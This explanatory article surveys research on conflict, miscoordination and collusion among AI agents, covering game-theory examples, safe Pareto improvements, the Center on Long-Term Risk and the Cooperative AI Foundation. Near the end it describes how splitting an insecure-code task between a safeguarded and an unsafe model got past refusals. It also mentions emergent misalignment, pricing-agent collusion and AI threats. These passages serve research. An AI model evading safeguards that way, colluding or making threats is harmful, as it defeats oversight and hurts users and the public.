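# Research on conflict, miscoordination and collusion among AI agents, and why AI labs took it up slowly

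## What the research studies and who does it

Multi-agent AI safety is the branch of AI safety research that studies the harm AI agents can do by interacting with one another. An agent here means an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, such as a program that searches the web and books a trip, or one that steers a car. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Most safety research studies whether a single agent serves its principal well, but two agents that each serve their own principal faithfully can together leave people worse off than necessary.

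*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a car park. A car waits in a narrow lane for another to pull out of a space, blocking the cars behind it. Suppose that software drives both the waiting car and the one behind it, and that each has the same instruction, to find its passenger a space. The first car would lose nothing by letting the second past if the second then drove on. But the second car's instruction favours taking the space, and its software cannot make a promise that the first can rely on, so the first car keeps blocking the lane. Neither agent has malfunctioned, but if the second car could have bound itself to drive on, its passenger would have saved time and the first passenger would still have had the space.

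Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, explain the jam by working backwards from the last move. Once the second car is past, its best move for its passenger is to take the space. The first car's software can predict this, so its best move is not to let the second car past. Cleverer software in either car would only reach the same result sooner. The passengers' interests partly overlap, since neither gains from the other's delay, but they also clash, since both want the space. This makes it a mixed-motive setting, in which the parties' goals are neither identical nor completely opposed.

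### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In a short workshop talk, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond (2023) sorted the possible failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. When both are true, the danger is miscoordination, in which the agents fail to act together to reach their goal. For example, two cars from the same taxi firm might meet head-on in a lane without markings, where each can keep left or keep right. The first number in each cell is the payoff to car A, and the second is the payoff to car B.

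| | Car B keeps left | Car B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Car A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither left nor right is better in this coordination game, so two cars that choose at random fail half the time. A convention solves the problem, but only if both cars follow the same one. Two cars that learned to drive in countries with opposite rules would fail every time they met, even if each drove perfectly at home.

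Conflict occurs in mixed-motive settings, when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none, as in the car park. The best-known model of conflict is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two cars from rival makers can each share what their cameras see of the road. A car that sends its data loses 1 point, in bandwidth and competitive advantage, and the car that receives the data gains 2.

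| | Car B shares | Car B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A shares** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Car A withholds** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If car B shares, car A gets 1 by sharing and 2 by withholding. If car B withholds, car A gets −1 by sharing and 0 by withholding. Withholding is better by 1 point either way, and the same is true for car B, so both withhold and get 0, although both could have had 1 by sharing. The same result holds whenever sharing loses the sender points and gains the receiver more than the sender loses. This is the simplest social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all end up worse off than if everyone had cooperated. Getting a different result requires changing the situation, for instance by having the cars meet repeatedly, so that each can respond to withholding by withholding, or by letting them make commitments that both can check.

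Hammond treats constant-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, as a separate case. The whole group has nothing to gain by cooperating in these games, though smaller groups within it may. The remaining failure is collusion, in which agents cooperate when their designers or society want them to compete or act independently. For example, if the pricing agents of two rival shops both keep prices high, the shops gain and their customers pay more.

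The ability to keep an agreement even when they could gain by breaking it would solve the two cars' problem, but the two shops' agents need the same ability to keep prices high. Whether a more cooperative model is safer therefore depends on whom it cooperates with and at whose expense.

### How a lab trains and tests a single model

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their engineers first give a neural network an enormous amount of text and gradually adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of a word. This stage, called pre-training, produces a model that can continue almost any text but has no consistent manner or purpose.

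In the next stage, post-training, people write or rank sample answers, and engineers adjust the model towards the answers those people prefer. The engineers also set the model tasks whose results a program can check, such as fixing faulty code, and reinforce what it did on successful attempts. To turn the model into an agent, they have it practise using tools such as a browser, a file system and a command line. Throughout, each score measures one model's performance. Other AI systems may take part, for instance as graders or simulated customers, but they are usually a fixed part of the exercise, and none of them represents the interests of a different principal.

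Before release, testers examine the finished model mostly through single-model evaluations, which test a model with no other independent agents present. They ask it questions with known answers. They also give it a task and some tools on a sealed-off computer, run it many times, and count how often it succeeds or does something forbidden. Specialists try to talk it into giving dangerous help. The lab then reports the safety results in a system card, a document released with the model.

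These tests are useful, since a model that deceives its own user is dangerous whatever other agents surround it. But they cannot fill in either of the tables above, because every cell depends on two choices. Keeping left earns car A one point or none depending on what car B does, so testing car A alone cannot determine which. The Cooperative AI Foundation's staff criticized this kind of testing in *New Report*, a February 2025 announcement, writing that today's AI systems "are developed and tested in isolation". The foundation funds the research it finds missing and gave no count of the labs' tests, so the statement is better read as a general description of practice at that date than as a measurement.

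### The Center on Long-Term Risk

Some of the earliest organised work on such failures came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London charity that reached the subject through a concern with suffering. Its staff want to reduce what they call s-risks, the risks that advanced AI leads to suffering that is large even compared with all the suffering otherwise expected in the future. In a March 2021 post, they wrote that they believed some of the largest s-risks involve agents that cause suffering deliberately, which could happen if a powerful system makes a threat during a conflict and carries it out. Making such systems more cooperative would lower this risk. It would also serve people who give suffering no special weight, because conflict between powerful systems could waste vast resources or threaten human survival.

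The case for this research depends largely on the claim that intelligence alone will not prevent conflicts among AI agents. The prisoner's dilemma shows that intelligence may not be enough, but not how often real systems would face such a dilemma. In a post, the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledged that some very smart people disagree with the claim, and it assumed for the purposes of the post that catastrophic conflict was likely enough to worry about. The Center had published Jesse Clifton's research agenda on cooperation and conflict among AI systems in January 2020.

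The organisation is older than that agenda. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, volunteers did all its work after its founding in July 2013, and its expenses in 2014 were $28,422. It operated as a project of a Swiss charity, the Effective Altruism Foundation, until the end of 2021, when it moved to an independent British charity. Its money comes from individual donors and institutions, including Macroscopic Ventures, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

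The Center on Long-Term Risk remains small. As of autumn 2026, its *Team* page lists nine staff, four research affiliates and eight summer fellows. Its *CLR Budget 2024* gives a median estimate of $2.86 million for that year's expenses and a budgeted figure of $3.75 million, excluding the separate fund from which it makes grants. The center lists budgets for each year up to 2025 but none for 2026. In December 2025 it asked donors for $400,000 towards its 2026 target without stating the total.

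Not all nine people work on agents in conflict, either. The appeal, *Center on Long Term Risk Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025*, describes two main lines of research. The conceptual line studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to agents' instructions that are certain to leave every principal at least as well off as before. The empirical line studies the "personas" of language models. Through it, the center helped discover emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples becomes malicious far more widely. The center says OpenAI and Anthropic both followed up on the work on emergent misalignment. Its work on safe Pareto improvements had reached the stage of drafting policies to propose to AI companies. So the part of its research that the labs visibly took up concerned the behaviour of single models.

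### "Cooperative AI" and its foundation

The name "cooperative AI" comes from the 2020 paper with the car park. Dafoe and colleagues wrote it for a workshop that December at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They defined the field as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. The field drew on older research. Computer scientists had simulated interacting agents since the 1970s, and Sarit Kraus had argued in 1997 for studying mixed-motive problems as well as those of pure common interest. Dafoe and colleagues wanted a common vocabulary and a name that made the purpose of the research clear, which they thought "multi-agent AI" and "game theory" did not.

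They organised much of the subject around four capabilities. Understanding means knowing what other agents believe, intend and can do, such as whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car. Communication includes building shared signals and overcoming mistrust; a car that idles in a narrow car park may need to tell the cars behind it why. Commitment is the ability to bind oneself to an action; the second car in that lane has no way to bind itself to drive on. Institutions are the rules and structures that make cooperation easier for everybody, from informal norms to congestion charges and legal systems.

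Each capability can also cause harm. An agent that understands others well can deceive them better, and one that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. Dafoe and colleagues devoted a section to these downsides, including collusion. The Cooperative AI Foundation later built this concern into its funding policy, and looks for work that advances beneficial skills faster than skills an agent could equally use to deceive or coerce.

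A commentary in *Nature* announced that foundation on 4 May 2021, within months of the paper, with a $15 million commitment from a Swiss nonprofit, the Center on Emerging Risk Research. More recent descriptions, such as the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, credit the $15 million to Macroscopic Ventures, which also funds the Center on Long-Term Risk.

The foundation makes grants, does some research and runs events for people entering the field. According to OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation*, a summary of its charity filings, its spending rose from about £92,000 in 2022 to £2.35 million in 2023, then fell to £1.73 million in 2024, while its workforce grew from three to five to six. Grants made up £1.03 million of the 2024 spending. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December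 2024* (2024) also records $3.0 million received that year from Macroscopic Ventures, part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. At the exchange rates of the time, that is close to the foundation's entire income of £2.37 million. It is unclear whether the $11.4 million is part of the original $15 million or additional to it.

A lack of money does not seem to have held the foundation back in 2024. It received a little more than 350 grant applications under a new process and funded three of them, for £657,000, with two more under revision. It ended the year with £2.72 million in reserve, against a target of roughly £150,000. It responded by describing more exactly what it wanted to fund and opening a track for early-career researchers, which suggests that good proposals were scarcer than money. The same accounts show sizeable efforts to develop more researchers who could write such proposals: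 a summer school for 46 junior researchers, a first group of 16 doctoral fellows from 150 applicants, and a contest for cooperative language-model agents that drew 197 participants.

By May 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's team page listed 11 staff. Fernández Ashman (2026), in *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, announced that Brigit Goebelbecker, from the British government's AI Security Institute, would become the foundation's first chief executive in October. The foundation's latest annual accounts on the charity register are for 2024, and its recruitment and team pages don't list a budget for 2026.

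People from the labs were involved from the beginning. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* had eight authors, seven of whom gave DeepMind as an affiliation. The eighth, Allan Dafoe, was then at Oxford and later joined DeepMind. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2021 page listed Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, as a prospective trustee, and he served until March 2025. The foundation's advisers in 2026 included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Ignorance of the problem is therefore a poor explanation for what the labs did or did not test, since some of their senior people were publicly associated with work on it by 2021.

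### The university groups

Much of the technical work takes place in universities, often with money from the same funders. The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant, of $500,000, helped to set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who also holds posts at Oxford. According to the foundation's *Announcements* page, the Center on Emerging Risk Research would provide another $3 million directly. FOCAL studies what game theory and decision theory should look like when the players are advanced machines instead of people or firms, and how such machines might avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation.

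The Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR) at Oxford, led by Jakob Foerster, studies agents that learn while interacting with each other. Each agent learns partly from the other's behaviour, so an agent that takes this into account can steer the other's learning towards a better result for both. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave £166,370 to help establish the group, enough to add its first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt.

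The foundation's other grants show that the subject spans a wide range of disciplines. It gave $347,424 to Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman at the University of Michigan for work on measuring how cooperative an agent is when its goals only partly match those of others. Max Kleiman-Weiner at the University of Washington received $293,574 to study how norms of cooperation arise among self-interested agents. A $500,000 grant supports a Stanford project in which human participants judge whether one simulated agent helped or hindered another. University groups seldom publish their budgets, so grants like these are the best available guide to their scale. Such a grant typically pays for a few researchers over two or three years.

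The field is small, and some people have held roles at more than one of its institutions. Clifton, who wrote the 2020 agenda, led the Center on Long-Term Risk until January 2025. He is now a trustee of both the center and the foundation, and a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures. Jonas Vollmer co-founded the center in 2013 and later co-founded Macroscopic Ventures. Lewis Hammond, who gave the 2023 talk and is the foundation's research director, was a summer fellow at the center in 2021. This overlap helps keep a young field cohesive, but it also means that one funder's judgement has strongly influenced which questions researchers could get funding to pursue.

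Larger sponsors have since appeared. In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation launched a $10 million funding call with the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the British research agency ARIA and Google DeepMind, according to the foundation's *Blog*. That is more than double what the foundation paid out in grants in 2023 and 2024 combined.

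## The Center on Long-Term Risk's work on conflict between AI systems

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out a research agenda on why very capable AI systems might end up in destructive conflict and what developers could do about it. "Transformative" AI is AI powerful enough to change society about as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Clifton drew on machine learning and game theory, and also on international relations, since states have long faced the same problem.

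The agenda focuses mainly on threats. In a preface to it, the Center on Long-Term Risk used the Cold War to show how dangerous threats can be, and singled out threats against altruistic values. For example, someone who wants a concession from an AI system that cares about the welfare of others could threaten to make others suffer. They suffer only if the system refuses and the other side carries out the threat. Doing so usually harms that side as well, and both sides would have preferred almost any settlement.

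Besides threats, the agenda covers strategic questions, such as whether one system or several will hold most of the power and whether attack will be easier than defence. Other topics include credibility (whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says), peaceful methods of bargaining, and experiments with existing learning algorithms. Clifton also wanted to know how the people overseeing AI systems would behave in a dispute.

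Some AI safety researchers doubted that this was the best use of effort. Commenting on the agenda's preface, a reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, wrote that the agenda made sense for people whose ethics give overwhelming weight to suffering. On other ethical views, the reviewer expected more from work on AI systems that don't care about people, because that failure seemed more likely and easier to address by technical means. A researcher who accepted this and worried mainly about human survival had a reason to study single systems first.

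### Why well-informed agents might fight

The standard account of wasteful conflict comes from the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fighting uses up resources, so two sides that could foresee the result should prefer to agree on a similar outcome without fighting. Fearon asked what could prevent such an agreement.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whether or not it wins. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A therefore gains from any split that gives it more than 50, and B gains from any split that leaves it more than 30, which means A gets less than 70. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. The range is 20 wide because a fight would waste 20 in total.

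Now suppose B wrongly believes that A's chance of winning is only 0.3. B expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a fight, so it will give A at most 40. A still wants at least 50, so no split satisfies both and they fight. If B had made a smaller mistake and put A's chance at 0.5, it would have given A up to 60, and they could have settled between 50 and 60. With these costs, a deal is impossible only when A's estimate of its own chance is more than 0.2 higher than B's estimate of it. If fighting cost each side 25, their estimates could differ by up to 0.5 and a deal would still be possible.

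A could try to correct B's mistake by telling it the truth. But B has reason to discount whatever A says, because A would also gain by exaggerating. If B believed that A's chance was 0.8, it would concede up to 90. Software might be able to reduce this problem of private information by letting others inspect its code. But the Center on Long-Term Risk pointed out in its 2021 overview of this research that the evidence about another agent may fit several explanations, and that each side in a dispute has reasons to hide information.

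Fearon's next obstacle, the inability to commit, can cause a fight even when both sides know everything. Suppose that A will hand over B's share of the prize only next year, and that by then A will be strong enough to win with probability 0.9. A promises B 40. But next year B could expect only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from a fight, so A could keep the whole prize without provoking one. B can foresee this, so it fights today, which is worth 30 to it. Both would have been better off if A could have bound itself to hand over the 40.

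The last obstacle is that some stakes can't be divided. If the prize is control of a single company, there may be no way to give A 60% of it. The two could instead hold a lottery that A has a 60% chance of winning. This is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, more than either would expect from fighting. But if B loses the lottery, it gets nothing, while a fight is still worth 30 to it, so the lottery only works if the loser can commit to accepting the result.

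The Center on Long-Term Risk added other causes to these. An agent might mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate. It might also want to harm others as an end in itself, perhaps because its training rewarded punishing rivals or doing better than them. Of all these causes, only the desire to harm others would be a failure of alignment.

Better commitments would help in the example of the delayed payment, but they can also cause conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If neither can immediately check what the other has done, both may lock in 60% and discover too late that their demands are incompatible. Each could instead promise to lower its demand if the other had made a conflicting one. But a system known to back down would invite high demands, so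 each has a reason to keep its commitment unconditional.

The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that later AI systems will probably be better at working out how to cooperate, but argues against leaving the problem to them because early decisions could limit what they can do. The first well-aligned systems will have to bargain over the design of their successors, and a bad commitment made at that stage may be impossible to undo. This argument supports avoiding irreversible mistakes more strongly than it supports solving every bargaining problem in advance.

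### Agents with different ideas of a fair split

Fearon's example doesn't determine where between 50 and 70 the two sides should settle. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues tested what happens when developers train agents separately and give them different ideas of a fair split. The paper's six authors included Clifton and Allan Dafoe, who was by then at DeepMind.

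Their simplest game is a version of "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two people want to go to a concert together but have different tastes. The first number in each cell is the payoff to player 1.

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the higher total payoff, 5 against 4, while Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, 2 against 1. Tossing a coin that both players can see has an expected payoff of 3 for player 1 and 1.5 for player 2, which is the best result if fairness is judged by multiplying the two payoffs. Each principle is reasonable, but if player 1 chooses the concert with the higher total and player 2 chooses the one that gives the worse-off player more, they go to different concerts and both get nothing.

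Stastny and colleagues compared this kind of game with social dilemmas, which have one obvious way to cooperate. They used repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the concert game, and two games in which agents move around a grid collecting coins. In the original Coin Game, a player gains 1 for any coin it takes but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of its colour, so both do best if each takes only coins of its own colour. In the bargaining version, some coins require both players to step on them together. Collecting only those coins gives the highest total payoff but favours one player. A more equal result requires letting the other player sometimes take a coin alone.

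The agents learned by two methods that earlier researchers had designed to produce cooperation. One, LOLA, adjusts an agent's behaviour to account for how the other agent will learn in response. The other is a form of tit-for-tat in which an agent learns one way of playing that benefits both sides and another that punishes, and switches to punishment when it detects cheating. The tit-for-tat agents had an explicit goal of maximising either the two sides' total payoff or that total minus a penalty for inequality.

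After training, the researchers paired some agents with partners from the same training run and others with partners from separate runs, as would happen if two companies' products met for the first time. In the social dilemmas, separately trained agents usually still cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse if they had the same idea of fairness and much worse if they had different ones. In the bargaining version of the Coin Game, tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook their partner's attempt at a fair split for cheating and punished it.

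Stastny and colleagues scored that game on a scale where 0 means that cooperation failed and 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two ideas of fairness. Two agents that both sought the highest total scored 0.82. When player 2 penalised inequality instead, the score fell to 0.12. When the players swapped goals, it was 0.92, presumably because the player who had to give something up was now the one that penalised inequality. So whether different ideas of fairness clash depends on who would have to make the sacrifice.

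The researchers then built agents that could follow more than one idea of fairness. Such an agent first checks whether its partner is pursuing a different fair split. If so, it picks again at random from the ideas it accepts. It punishes only cheating. Giving player 2 this flexibility raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69. In the concert game, agents failed to coordinate only when they had no idea of fairness in common.

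A partner could exploit an agent's flexibility. An agent that accepts either split will end up with whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. Stastny and colleagues argued that this tradeoff between flexibility and exploitability is fundamental, because an agent that does well against many kinds of partner gives some of them a reason to hold out for more.

The experiments were a demonstration in very small games, and the agents knew each other's payoffs exactly, which real negotiators rarely do. The LOLA results for the bargaining version of the Coin Game add little, since nearly all those agents had learned roughly the same equal split and had little to disagree about. Anthropic's 2026 experiments with Claude agents that had incompatible instructions are closer to how companies use AI systems now. But the 2021 results did show that a developer could test an agent thoroughly with copies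 of itself and miss a failure that appears as soon as the agent deals with another developer's agent.

### Surrogate goals

If flexibility invites exploitation, another approach is to let agents bargain as hard as they otherwise would but reduce the harm when they fail to agree. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to do this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a blog post the next year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's research list *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

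An agent with a surrogate goal cares about something that doesn't matter, so that others will threaten that instead of something that matters. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of wanting nobody to press a harmless button. Suppose a threatener will damage the factory an agent runs unless the agent hands over 20. The damage would cost the agent 50 and the threatener 5. The agent gives in to such threats 80% of the time. On average the threatener gains 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 15, and the agent loses 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26.

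Now suppose the principal changes the agent's goals so that it responds to a threat to press the button as it would to a threat against the factory. The threatener loses only 4 by pressing the button. The agent still gives in 80% of the time, so the threatener gains an average of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 4 = 15.2 by threatening to press the button, slightly more than by threatening the factory. The principal's average loss falls from 26 to 16, because when the agent refuses, the threatener presses the button and the factory keeps running.

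The change works only if the agent's responses stay the same. If it cared less about the button than about the factory, the threatener would go back to threatening the factory. If it gave in to threats against the button more often, its principal would lose more.

### Safe Pareto improvements and the Demand Game

Oesterheld later generalised the idea with Vincent Conitzer in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). The paper studies principals who let representatives act for them and can change the representatives' instructions. A safe Pareto improvement must leave no principal worse off, whatever the representatives would otherwise have done, so the principals don't need to know how likely each outcome is.

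In their main example, the Demand Game, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each country has a commission of experts decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country with an army will invade one without. The first number in each cell is Aliceland's payoff.

| | Bobbesia: armed, demands | Bobbesia: armed, refrains | Bobbesia: unarmed, demands | Bobbesia: unarmed, refrains |
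|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: armed, demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: armed, refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: unarmed, demands** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: unarmed, refrains** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is better for a country whatever the other does, so the commissions will ignore the unarmed options. That leaves the four cells at the top left. Each commission would like to demand the desert while the other refrains, but if both demand it, the countries go to war and each gets −3. The commissions could each demand the desert with probability 1/4, in which case war happens one time in sixteen and each country gets 0.75 on average. But they might play differently, and the countries can't reliably predict how.

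The countries could order both commissions to refrain, which would give each country a payoff of 1. Aliceland might object that its commission could have won the desert, for a payoff of 2. Neither country can be sure that a fixed settlement is better for it than letting the commissions decide, because neither knows how the commissions would have played.

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that the countries tell their commissions to use only the unarmed options. The countries also tell them to treat an unarmed clash, in which both demand the desert, as if it were worth −3 to each side, although it's really worth 1. The commissions then face these payoffs:

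| | Bobbesia's commission demands | Bobbesia's commission refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland's commission demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland's commission refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These are the same numbers as in the top-left corner of the larger table. If the commissions play the new game as they would have played the old one, the countries' payoffs change only when both commissions demand the desert. That outcome used to be a war, worth −3 to each country, and is now a quarrel between unarmed delegations, worth 1 to each. If Aliceland's commission would have won the desert with an army, it now wins it without one, and Aliceland still gets 2. If both commissions would have refrained, both countries still get 1. Neither country is worse off in any outcome, however likely the commissions are to demand the desert. If each demands it with probability 1/4, the average payoff rises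 from 0.75 to 1.

Neither country can safely give up its army alone, so each makes its instruction conditional. Aliceland tells its commission to play the new game if Bobbesia has given a matching instruction, and otherwise to raise an army and demand the desert. A country that backed out would then receive a payoff of at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that such conditional instructions can keep any safe Pareto improvement stable if the original instructions would have given each principal at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

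In some games only one principal needs to change its instructions. For example, a robot may be tempted to steal a resource it shares with another robot, so the other robot has to guard it closely. If the first robot's owner rules out stealing and adjusts the robot's goals to fit, the other robot can stop guarding, and both owners gain. Oesterheld and Conitzer also showed that deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists can be computationally very hard in large games (it is NP-complete), but becomes much easier if the representatives can also use newly invented actions.

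### Assumptions and objections

The guarantee in the Demand Game depends on two assumptions about the commissions. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and removing such options does not change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games have the same structure and neither contains such an option. The guarantee also requires that each country can see the other's instructions, that the instructions bind the commissions, and that the commissions cannot make further commitments of their own.

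The assumption about games with the same structure is easy to doubt. People often settle on an option because of its name or history, and a commission might take fewer risks over a war than over a quarrel, even if its instructions assign both the same number. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest including anything of this kind that affects the decision in the description of the game, so that two games with different contexts would count as different games. This keeps the theory consistent but makes the guarantee apply to fewer cases. That seems a serious limitation for language models, whose answers can depend on wording, though only testing could show how serious.

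Even if the commissions behave as assumed, the countries have an incentive to interfere. With war ruled out, a country always gets a higher true payoff by demanding the desert. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the other side also demands it, and 2 instead of 1 if the other side refrains. A country that could secretly tell its commission to demand every time would do so. The other country might suspect this and refuse to take part.

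The Center on Long-Term Risk has two candidate conditions for preventing this. "Participation independence" requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the improvement. "Foreknowledge independence" requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the counterpart wouldn't take part. Suppose an agent demands 60% whatever its counterpart decides, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the counterpart would stay out. It meets the first condition but not the second. The Center hasn't settled which condition agents need.

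Either way, someone has to check for participation independence, which concerns what an agent would have done in a situation that never happened. Reading the agent's instructions isn't enough. Software is easier to inspect than a human commission, but showing how a large neural network would have behaved in other circumstances is much harder than showing the text of a contract. The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes that surrogate goals might make this easier, but lists it as an open question. If a principal hands all the bargaining to an agent with a surrogate goal, others might only need to check that the principal had changed the agent's goal.

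The parties might also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Suppose Aliceland could choose another unarmed option, under which it peacefully takes the desert if both sides demand it. Aliceland would prefer the improvement that includes this option, and Bobbesia would prefer the original one, so the countries would be bargaining again. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this difficulty but reply that a country can agree to whichever improvement the other insists on. It may get less than it hoped, but in games like this one it still avoids war.

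*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) takes a different approach, called renegotiation. Each agent makes its original demand. If the demands clash, each agent proposes a less destructive outcome, and they accept it if their proposals match. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two agents deciding what values to build into a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation, they still make these demands, but when the demands clash, both agree to compete for control without the device.

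DiGiovanni and colleagues also found conditions under which each agent would choose this for itself and end up no worse off than if it had given in completely. These conditions are demanding, because agents must commit at the same time, be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments, and expect that opponents who refuse to renegotiate won't punish them for being willing to. The Center on Long-Term Risk says in its research agenda that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers an unconditional fallback, which invites exploitation.

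Oesterheld has raised a more basic problem. Even if new instructions are better than the original ones, principals shouldn't necessarily adopt them, because other instructions might be better still. It is unclear why Aliceland should compare the unarmed game only with leaving the commissions alone, and not with every other instruction it could give. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to avoid the problem by finding a change that improves on any strategy the agents might have started with.

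The case for safe Pareto improvements is strongest when agents can inspect each other, can keep commitments and don't bargain harder because of the improvement. Future AI systems might meet these conditions better than governments do, but nobody has shown that current systems meet them.

### What the Center works on now

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that developers or early systems might rule them out by accident. For example, a company might forbid its AI system from changing its own goals without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed the people who could give approval, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for that case, but a lab might well hesitate to add one, since there are good reasons for rules against an AI system changing its own goals.

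The Center's current research agenda has three parts. One is to test whether existing language models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, or make clear mistakes about what a safe Pareto improvement is. The Center wants to share the results with safety teams at AI companies, but it is cautious about using them in training because a model that learned to avoid commitments in general might also put off useful ones.

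Another part is theoretical work on when agents would choose to take part. The Center wants to turn this work into a short argument for technical staff at AI companies. It plans to ask them to keep the option open where that takes little effort, rather than to make demanding changes to training. The remaining part prepares for AI systems to do some of the research. The Center has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, though useful for some tasks.

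Conflict between AI systems is only part of the Center on Long-Term Risk's work. In its *2025 Plans*, the Center assigned most of that year's research effort to experiments with language models, on a topic that outsiders would easily understand. The candidates were how models behave in long interactions with each other, the personas that models develop, and the use of AI for strategy research. By the end of the year the Center had chosen personas. For 2026 it planned to hire one to three more researchers for that work, and one conceptual researcher to study when its interventions would be safe to use.

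Some of the experimental work still concerns conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes unpublished research on whether training a model on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss makes it spiteful elsewhere. The review also states that the Center's research is primarily about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation among powerful AI systems. That is still a fair description of its purpose, although much of its experimental work studies single models. The 2025 plans suggest this is partly because the Center wanted a subject on which it could collaborate with the frontier labs.

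## The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks

In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a wider survey than the Center on Long-Term Risk's work, which concentrates on how powerful systems come into conflict. The survey also covers miscoordination and collusion, and draws on network science and computer security as well as game theory. Hammond led the work and reused the title of his 2023 talk. His 43 co-authors include Clifton, Conitzer, Oesterheld and several researchers at Google DeepMind. The project grew out of discussions in 2023 with members of what is now Britain's AI Security Institute, and some of the case studies come from a 2023 hackathon.

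### Why safer single agents would not be enough

Hammond and colleagues argue that groups of agents pose different risks from single agents, and that making single agents safer will not necessarily remove those risks. Agents that serve their principals faithfully can still clash if their principals' interests conflict, as in the car park. Errors that are tolerable in one system can build up as they pass through many. A group may also be able to do things none of its members can do alone.

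"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" supports its point about groups with an experiment in which Jones and colleagues tried to get language models to write insecure code. They used Claude 3 Opus, which was capable but had strict safeguards, and a version of Llama 2 70B, which was less capable and whose safeguards no longer worked. Each model alone succeeded in less than 3% of attempts. When the researchers gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts of the work to Claude and the harmful parts to Llama, 43% of attempts succeeded.

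This attack shows a limit of testing models one at a time. Testers could establish that Claude refuses harmful requests without learning how much it could contribute to a harmful project that is split into harmless-looking pieces. The attack doesn't show two safe agents becoming dangerous by themselves, because people directed it and one of the two models was already unsafe.

Hammond and colleagues also claim that researchers have neglected these risks. They attribute this partly to the rarity of multi-agent systems, many of which ran in controlled places such as automated warehouses, and partly to the many problems that even single agents present. They base the claim on a reading of the literature, without counting papers or tests. They point to well-known surveys of AI safety that deal with individual systems. They also note that nobody had really applied methods such as LOLA, which let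 agents steer each other's learning, to agents built on language models.

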